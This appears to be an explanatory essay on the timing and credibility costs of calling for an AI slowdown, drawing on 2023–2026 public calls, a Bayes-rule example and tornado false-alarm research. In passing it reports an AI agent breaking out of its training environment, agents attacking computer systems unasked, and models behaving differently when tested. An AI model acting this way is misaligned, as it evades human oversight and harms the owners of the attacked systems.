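# When to call for an AI slowdown, and what calling too early costs

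## What a call for an AI slowdown asks for

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have publicly asked for the development of advanced AI to slow down or stop, and more recently the heads of the largest AI companies have too. They fear that companies will build systems capable of catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control, before anyone knows how to make them safe. Such a public demand is a *call*. The caller may want a *pause*, a temporary stop to training or developing the most capable systems, or a *slowdown*, which limits how fast capabilities advance while development continues. Some advocates refer to a slowdown as "pacing".

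An advocate who shares the fear has to decide when to call for a slowdown. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the advocate has no evidence that would settle the argument with a doubter. If the advocate calls for a slowdown now and the danger turns out to be absent or far off, people may not listen later, when they need to. Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky because a slowdown takes time to arrange. Rival companies must agree to it, legislators may have to pass laws, and somebody must check that everyone complies. By the time the evidence convinces everybody, there may be too little time left to do all that.

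### How companies build and test frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train such models, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Information Security Buzz divides the development of a model into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train the model on a vast amount of it, fine-tune the model on smaller and more targeted data, build it into a product, deploy it, and then monitor how it performs. Pre-training gives the model its broad abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. The public gets access to the model only at deployment, which people usually call release.

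A ban on releases alone would not stop developers from using unreleased models to build new ones. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos but declined to offer it to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's own researchers were still using it to help build its successors. In a company poll of 130 of them in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos as with no AI, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats that figure as somewhat too high.

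Anyone who calls for a slowdown has to say which stage of AI development to slow. Anthropic has tried slowing several. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, had held back launches, and would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve large training runs and deployments separately.

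Developers look for danger with dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three methods:

- Automated tests put fixed questions to the model. One consists of 322 questions, written by virologists, about the practical know-how of a virology laboratory.
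- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model.
- Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.

Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse. Their results can also be inconclusive. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers strengthened their safeguards after tests could not rule out that models would help novices with biological weapons. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour. An advocate who waits for a conclusive test result may therefore wait a long time.

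Most of the 2026 calls are based on concerns about *recursive self-improvement*. In its strict sense, which Anthropic used in June 2026, the phrase means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic said that AI could not yet do this. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging and could run a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person, but people still made most of the decisions about what to work on. The fear is that as models build their successors, small faults in one model could compound faster than people could find them. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He applied it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he said was starting to happen across the industry. People who agree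 on every fact about AI research can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, so anyone who bases a call on it has to say which sense they mean.

### The main calls, March 2023 to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
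- 4 June 2026: Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development.
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities.
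- 30 November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a US law, among them speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- 30 November 2026: In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people.

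The companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By the end of November, Congress had passed no law on the matter, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

### From an outright pause to the means of pausing

These callers do not all want the same thing, and some of them reject what others ask for.

The most demanding request is an unconditional pause, which would begin without waiting for any further event. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for one at a New York conference in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that he wanted an indefinite stop to the biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for biology. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more secure. Hendrycks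 had earlier favoured narrow technical rules, but said he now wanted something blunter because the companies had blocked those rules for years. His demand therefore grew partly for political reasons, so its size is a poor guide to how much more dangerous he thinks AI has become.

A pause that starts unconditionally can still have conditions for ending. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it.

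In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily stop if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify. Another advocate might make a pause depend on a sign of danger, such as a test result, instead of on what rivals do. If a pause depends on rivals, it may never happen, however dangerous the models become, because they may never agree to it. If it depends on a danger sign, the sign may appear before anyone has built a way to respond. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed way of lifting the pause and somebody to adjudicate, but it did not propose any of these in June.

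Amodei's September essay proposes a limit on pace. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei wrote. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm this. In November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman want to limit the level of capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan under which a company could pass each capability threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. That limit would amount to a pause if the safeguards were never developed.

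The mildest request is for the means to pause later. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July argued that society may need to buy time, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI has similarly asked for an international body able to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

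Journalists tend to report these requests as stronger than they are. When Anthropic asked for the option to pause, Fortune published *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) with the words "urges a global pause on development" in the headline. After the November statements, Axios wrote, in an article reprinted by Ya Libnan, that the leading companies were begging "to be slowed down or stopped", although Amodei had explicitly rejected stopping that same day. Two examples are thin evidence, but they suggest that a careful advocate who asks only for the tools may later have to answer for a demand to halt that they never made.

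A company can also pause its own work without asking anything of others or needing their agreement. Altman and Brockman say that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. Constantin quotes them as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic says, though, that a pause by one lab achieves much less than a joint one, because it mainly changes which company is ahead.

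### Whether the danger is real, whether slowing helps, and whether to say so now

Arguments about a slowdown usually mix three questions: whether the danger is real, whether a slowdown would reduce it, and whether calling for one now would do more good than harm. Several of the people quoted above answer yes to one and no to another.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei worried afterward that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. Others are much less worried. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the group's own research, which disputes that recursive self-improvement in software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific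 American in June, before the attack, that the growing share of code written by AI showed a helpful technology and not "a great leap". His point was about code, so it does not bear on whether agents will launch attacks nobody asked for.

Someone can accept the danger and still doubt that slowing down would help, as Amodei did about the 2023 letter. He had been working on AI's risks since 2016, but he thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compared using them to study alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

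If he is right, a call can come too early even when the danger is real and everyone believes the caller, because the time it gains is of little use. But his argument covers only technical research on the models. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the 2023 pause to go with faster work on regulators, auditing and the tracking of large pools of computing power, none of which had to wait for better models. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build and that the world does not have decades this time, which is a reason to have started on the institutions in 2023.

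There are other reasons to doubt that a slowdown would help. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who sat on the same panel as Hendrycks, objected that enforcement would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's report. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) judged that their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it in place today, but conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist.

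Political will depends partly on what people say in public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge requires that people who share a view also know that the others hold it. They can learn this from a public list of names, but not while everyone worries in private. PauseAI also argues that a movement has to build its strength before an opportunity opens, because it cannot do so in the weeks after a shock.

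One reason not to call for a slowdown now is that listeners may judge the speaker instead of the message. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI's harms worse, but objected to Amodei setting the pace because his company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Ya Libnan reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a set of rules that giant companies can afford but start-ups can't. Both objections are reasons to expect that a company head's call will persuade fewer people than the same words from someone with nothing to gain, though neither is evidence that AI is safe. An independent advocate avoids that suspicion but has no training run to delay to show they are serious.

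## Estimating what an early call costs in credibility

An early call can cost an advocate trust, but it can also earn some, so an estimate of the cost has to count both.

### How a call loses trust

A forecast that gives a date can visibly fail. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which unchecked development leads to a superintelligence that destroys humanity. Nine months later Kokotajlo thought AI systems would take longer to learn to code autonomously. The Irish Examiner reported the change under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

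The date may also have helped the scenario find readers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. The same article gave early coverage to the group's next essay, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, so the group still had an audience after the revision. Other predictions can't be judged yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out what AI systems must be able to do by the start of July 2027 for Anthropic's prediction not to be clearly false.

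Listeners also compare the size of a demand with what they can see AI doing. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, proposed outside audits, strict security and a duty to halt models that developers could not prove trustworthy. Its lowest threshold was 10^23 training operations, and Meta had already released a model above it for anyone to download. Critics of AI safety advocates tend to count low thresholds as failed forecasts, although the proposal did not predict that such models would cause a catastrophe.

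Even a proportionate demand can sound absurd to someone with other worries. In his newsletter, *Import AI 410*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes a senior policymaker who spends the morning on a land war, inflation and terrorist plots. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells the policymaker that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone. Clark shares much of the fear, but thinks people who hold it often don't notice how they sound.

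Campaigners can also lose trust because of who is associated with their cause. If a polarising politician took up the word "pause", opponents of that politician might reject the idea for that reason alone. Campaigners also cannot choose their sympathisers. A man linked to an attack in 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but it still had to answer for him.

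Finally, people may tire of warnings. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, describes the worry that sceptical listeners become desensitised and so put themselves in more danger, but presents it as a long-held belief rather than a finding.

### How a call gains trust

People who call for a slowdown gain the most credibility when events prove them right, but they also gain some when respected people come to share their view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was saying publicly that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. His estimate makes the same claim sound less eccentric when it comes from an outsider, though it doesn't prove that earlier callers were right.

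Repetition makes an idea familiar, and each endorsement makes the next one easier. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using a message about extinction to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. According to the article, this message probably wouldn't move the wider public, so a call for a slowdown may gain trust with one audience and not another.

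A large demand can also make a smaller one look reasonable. Social movement researchers call the people who make the large demand the *radical flank*. Campaigners for a pause point to animal advocacy, where some groups attack meat companies while others negotiate with them, which gives the companies a reason to prefer the negotiators.

That gain goes to the moderates, though, and the radical flank may end up worse off. In an October 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe complained that Amodei had used his company's safety framework to make a moratorium look like the far end of an already extreme view. The framework was a policy linking test results to safeguards or a halt. An advocate who calls for a full stop may therefore help the cause while losing personal credibility. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether anyone else is making the moderate demand.

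### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief based on new evidence. A listener starts with how strongly they believe each explanation, then considers how probable the evidence would be if each were true.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a caller is a sound judge of AI risk and a 40 percent chance that the caller is an alarmist, who would warn of catastrophe whatever the facts. The caller warns of an AI disaster without giving a date, and three quiet years follow. Suppose the chance of three quiet years was 80 percent if the caller is sound, because a real danger may take longer to appear, and 98 percent if the caller is an alarmist. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

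Now picture 1,000 such callers. Of the 600 sound ones, 480 would see three quiet years (0.8 × 600). Of the 400 alarmists, 392 would (0.98 × 400). That makes 872 callers whose warnings nothing followed, and 480 of them are sound. The listener's trust should therefore be:

480 / (480 + 392) ≈ 55 percent

Three uneventful years have cost the caller about five points.

Suppose the caller had said "within a year" instead. Quiet should be unlikely after a sound caller says that, with a probability of perhaps 0.2. Only 120 of the 600 sound callers would then see quiet, along with the same 392 alarmists, so trust falls to 120 / 512, or about 23 percent.

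The same method gives the gain if disaster does arrive:

| What the caller said | Trust before | Trust after quiet | Trust after the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 60% | 55% | 94% |
| "Within a year" | 60% | 23% | 98% |

Naming a date adds four points if the caller is right and takes away 32 more if the caller is wrong. If the same probabilities applied to each further three-year stretch, nine quiet years would bring the undated caller down to about 45 percent, still well above someone whose one-year forecast had failed once.

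A *conditional call* is a statement made in advance that a pause or slowdown should follow if a named event occurs. It risks even less credibility because it includes no forecast of when the event will happen. A period without the event is about as likely whether the caller is sound or an alarmist, so trust stays near 60 percent.

Advocates need not hide a date they believe in. Someone who thinks disaster within a year is 80 percent likely should expect to gain trust by announcing it. Advocates risk losing trust when they name a date for effect. A caller who privately sees an 80 percent chance of three quiet years, but says "within a year" to get attention, should expect trust in them to end up at 23 percent at least four times in five.

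The example leaves out a good deal. Listeners may assume a deadline that the caller never gave. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. That forecast can't fail until 2043, yet critics were soon accusing him of crying wolf. Listeners also disagree about what counts as a quiet period. The attack on computer systems by OpenAI agents in July 2026 was not a catastrophe, but a listener could reasonably treat it as evidence in favor of those calling for a slowdown.

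Trust is also only one of the things that decide whether people act. A listener with only 23 percent trust in a caller may still support a precaution that requires little sacrifice, because the possible loss is so large. A precaution that requires much more, such as halting the biggest training runs, would probably need more trust. The example also has only two kinds of caller. It leaves out people who see the danger correctly but misjudge when it will come, and they may be common.

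### The GPT-2 warning, five years on

Clark puts himself in that third group. In 2019 he worked at OpenAI, which had built GPT-2, a model that could write passable text. The company published a list of possible misuses and at first released only part of the technology. Many people saw this as marketing or as a violation of academic openness. *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) reviews what the company had said.

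Every misuse on the list happened, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. But most of the misuse came years later, with much better models, and as of 2024 Clark thought it had mattered less than the company expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade content for money, was not on the list. He concluded that people in AI policy have a poor record of predicting when a harm will arrive, how widespread it will be and how severe.

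He also thought the warning had backfired. Other groups built and released models like GPT-2 partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and he suspected that an ordinary open release would have led to fewer copies. Holding the technology back could not have worked for long anyway, since by his rough estimate the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $100,000 in 2019 to $500 five years later. He regretted that OpenAI had tested so few of its claims. It had run a study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones, which helped ground the discussion, but it had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

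By 2024 this had led Clark to disagree with several proposals, including licences to develop AI and a temporary worldwide shutdown of development. He argued that governments rarely give back powers they receive, and that advocates who think they are saving the human race underestimate the opposition they create. He preferred a few measures that would be useful in any future. He still supported one from the GPT-2 announcement, which recommended that governments track what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

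Clark's evidence is most relevant to warnings about misuse. OpenAI was holding back its own product and asked no one else to stop, and none of the misuses it listed was a catastrophe. Clark also had an interest, since Anthropic would have had to comply with any licensing rules. But his admission about timing is easier to believe because it counts against his own record. He also wrote that significant regulation might become necessary if models kept improving as he expected, and two years later Anthropic asked for the option of a pause.

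### Past technology panics and the charge of crying wolf

The 40 percent chance of alarmism in the example is an estimate, and many people base such estimates on history. At a New York conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. The journalist Kevin Roose, who chaired the discussion, thought AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended.

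Guo's examples don't hold up well because they were fears of local harm. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 demanded that electricity companies bury their wires after a lineman died in them. A better match is the 2008 lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the plaintiff thought might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. But the physicists were confident and the alarm came from outside the field, whereas many of the people alarmed about AI are leading researchers. They could still be wrong, but their warning isn't the same kind of evidence as a layman's lawsuit.

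People also remember the "millennium bug" as a panic over nothing. Programmers had spent years repairing software that stored dates with two-digit years, and the feared failures largely did not happen. Someone whose warning works can end up looking like an alarmist, and the Bayes example leaves this out too.

Roose's complaint is about the advocates' own record. The best-known appeals of 2023, including the Future of Life Institute's letter, gave no date for a catastrophe, so a few years without one cannot refute them. But people who thought they heard a date can lose patience as those years pass.

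In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They accepted only four as false alarms. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third.

That result offers limited reassurance to anyone thinking of raising an alarm, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and scientists were later highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. They excluded alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. An advocate can lose credibility over a mistaken alarm even if regulators don't act on it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also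 objected that the underlying study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

The sociologist Allan Mazur's study of 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971 gives a higher figure. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. The false-alarm rate was 42 percent, close to the listener's starting figure, though famous controversies are not a fair sample of all warnings. Alarms were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or citizen groups. The amount of press hype made no difference. This suggests that a call for an AI slowdown is more likely to be right if it rests on published research than if it rests on the campaign's own authority.

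One of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted shows why people sometimes call early anyway. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions. A government advisory committee recommended vaccinating the whole US population. One member suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but others thought distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. Stockpiling would have been the medical equivalent of a conditional call, and it would have worked only if the doses could be delivered between the signal and the outbreak.

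### Whether to ask for less than one believes

If large demands reduce trust, an advocate may be tempted to ask for less and keep the rest private. Leahy and Gabe attacked this practice. They said they had met many people in AI safety who believed that all progress toward human-level AI should stop but publicly endorsed milder measures because they feared that nobody would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe consider it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, whatever the motive.

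They also thought keeping quiet was self-defeating, because each person who does so makes speaking out harder for the others. When Leahy and Gabe asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed, and the silence of those who privately agreed made that claim believable. Junior staff copy their leaders' caution, so the misleading impression spreads.

The objection is strong against people who conceal their views, and weaker against those who campaign for a second-best policy. One reader of *Lying is cowardice not strategy* gave the example of somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. That is honest as long as the person doesn't deny preferring $20. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom the essay had accused by name, replied in the comments that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building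 AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, but that it would be costly and would probably need clearer evidence first. Another commenter doubted that large demands help at all. This commenter thought that pressing climate scientists to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the climate cause, while saying plainly that climate change was dangerous had helped it.

Evasion can also damage trust. A reader replying to Leahy and Gabe recalled Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator raised the remark and asked about jobs, Altman talked about jobs, and another witness told the committee that Altman had not stated his worst fear.

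Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks listeners notice when a request is too mild for the danger described. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less asked AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, a friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that a milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary industry regulation, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He conceded that the veto fitted both theories, and evidence that is equally probable under two theories gives no reason to prefer either.

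His better evidence comes from a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which they say bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of about seven national security professionals they approached for an endorsement, five gave strong praise. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and some members of Congress praised the book only in private. This suggests that blunt speech can win over serious people, though it doesn't show how many of them will say so in public.

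Campaigners for a pause add that silence also does harm. If people who fear AI stay out of public debate, the public will hear mostly from AI companies. When they take jobs at those companies to make them safer, outsiders may also wonder how dangerous the technology really is. Advocates can't plan to wait until the last safe moment, because nobody knows exactly where the dangerous threshold lies. By then people may depend on AI too heavily to want to stop, or the question may have split along party lines. These are good reasons to start building support early, and advocates can do that without naming a year. Those who would stop AI today can say so openly while campaigning for a pause that begins only when a stated danger appears.

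## What research on false alarms and outspoken experts shows

The Bayes example used invented numbers, but researchers have measured similar effects, mainly in studies of severe-weather warnings, climate campaigning and protest. A few have begun to test messages about AI.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio. It varies by county, so researchers can compare counties where the National Weather Service is often wrong with counties where it does better.

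Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, made that comparison for tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, they expected 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. False alarms mattered about as much as how far ahead the warning came. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

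They counted casualties, though, and did not observe what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households soon after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and completed 804 interviews about how people had responded. They estimated that each additional ten percentage points in a county's false alarm rate was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action. Only 11 percent of the households responded to the survey, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

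In the same study, a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted what people did, but their own impression of it did not. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most of their counties more than half of the warnings had been false. This is odd, because if people lose trust by counting failed warnings, they should have a rough idea of the count. Perhaps the failures affect them without their noticing, or counties with more false alarms may differ in some other way that the regression didn't account for.

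*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. The paper uses four online surveys from 2016, covering about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern US states. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

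In the same surveys, about 58 percent of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess the next warning. After a false alarm, respondents reported much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger. These answers are encouraging for anyone considering raising an alarm, though people often describe themselves as more sensible than they are.

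### Why the tornado studies disagree

The gap between the two surveys is too wide to be due to chance. If the slope Trainor and colleagues estimated had held in the Southeast, the odds of acting would have been about 86 percent lower in a county where every warning was a false alarm than in one with no false alarms. Lim and colleagues instead estimated a small increase, which was not statistically significant.

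One possible reason is that false alarms in the Southeast were already so common that a few more may have made little difference. The average respondent there lived in a county where 87 percent of warnings had been false, and for about 30 percent of respondents, all of them had been. The people who thought false alarms were common and acted anyway may have formed that belief because they acted, since someone who goes down to the cellar at every warning has more chances to notice the false ones.

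People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, including a few who mentioned lies. If an advocate warns about AI and the predicted harm doesn't happen, some people will presumably see the warning as reasonable and others will think it should never have been given. In the tornado data, at least, a person's definition did not predict whether they took action.

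People who trust a warning may still fail to act on it because they have no good way to respond. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day. These people had followed the forecasts closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. The mobile-home parks where most of the victims died had no storm shelters. The sample is tiny and leaves out the dead, who may have behaved differently, but the study is still a good reason not to assume that inaction means disbelief. A legislator who does nothing about a call for an AI slowdown may fully believe it but have no workable bill to vote for.

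Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, came closest to measuring trust in the messenger. According to the summary by Lim and colleagues, the study found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service and weakened people's intention to respond to later warnings. So staying silent can also damage credibility, a risk the Bayes example left out.

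For volcanoes, failing to warn may be a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* compares a false alarm with two failures to warn. In 1976, officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, in the Caribbean, and the eruption they feared never came, but later observers judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. But volcanologists have a duty to warn, whereas an AI campaigner who wrongly stays silent may face no criticism, because nobody was relying on them.

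Reviews of the wider literature don't settle whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a 2020 review of how people respond to repeated emergencies, cites many reports of people who died because several false alarms had made them less willing to evacuate. It adds that some of this reluctance may be real exhaustion, since evacuating is hard work. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) is more hopeful, saying that false alarms generally don't reduce response as long as people understand the basis for the warning. The briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* reports that warnings become less effective at prompting early action for hazards with many false alarms, but that openness from the agency can limit this effect.

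This evidence suggests that the Bayes example was too simple, because it assumed the listener knew exactly how often the caller had been wrong. Real listeners seem not to know this, and their impression depends partly on whom they already trust. Trainor and colleagues found that people with more faith in their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the actual rate. An AI advocate's critics will probably remember a failed forecast for years after supporters have forgiven it.

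A tornado warning comes from an official forecaster, asks people to shelter for perhaps half an hour, and proves right or wrong the same day. A call for an AI slowdown usually comes from someone with a cause, asks companies to give up a great deal, and may stay unresolved for years. The larger sacrifice should make listeners less forgiving, but the lack of a clear outcome should make it harder to say the caller was wrong.

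### Warnings with and without odds

Laboratory experiments avoid one weakness of the tornado studies, because the experimenter decides how many false alarms each participant gets. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, university students played managers responsible for a town's icy roads. On each of 60 winter nights, they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. With those costs, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20 percent.

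A computer aid advised most participants when to apply salt. Its threshold was a 10 percent chance of freezing for some participants and 20, 30 or 40 percent for others. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salt | False alarms, as a share of its recommendations | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Influence on decisions (1.00 = none) |
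|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

People trusted the aids more when they gave fewer false alarms, which is consistent with the fable. But the aid that waited for a 40 percent chance of freezing missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. People said they trusted that aid most, yet its advice had no measurable influence on what they did. An advocate who stays quiet until the evidence is strong may likewise be respected but of little use.

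Moving the threshold from 20 to 30 percent did not significantly change people's decisions or how far they followed the advice. Stating the chance of freezing alongside the recommendation improved both. In an earlier version of the task, participants who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing lasting damage, but it covered only one session at a computer.

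Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, distinguished advice to carry on as usual from advice to do something different. In their experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. In each round, some saw the probability of the loss, some saw a recommendation, some saw both and some saw neither.

In the version most like an AI slowdown, protection was expensive, at 75 tokens. Without a forecast, the best policy was to take the risk, and most players did. When the danger rose enough to make paying worthwhile, players paid 62 percent of the time if they saw only a recommendation to pay, and 88 percent of the time if they saw the probability. False alarms made players less willing to depart from their usual choice, especially when they had seen a recommendation without a probability. They remained just as willing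 to follow advice to carry on as usual.

A call for a slowdown is advice to depart from the usual course, and false alarms weaken that kind of advice. Explaining how the call was reached may not help much. In a follow-up experiment, Bolton and Katok told some players the formula behind the recommendations, but found little evidence that this could replace giving the probability.

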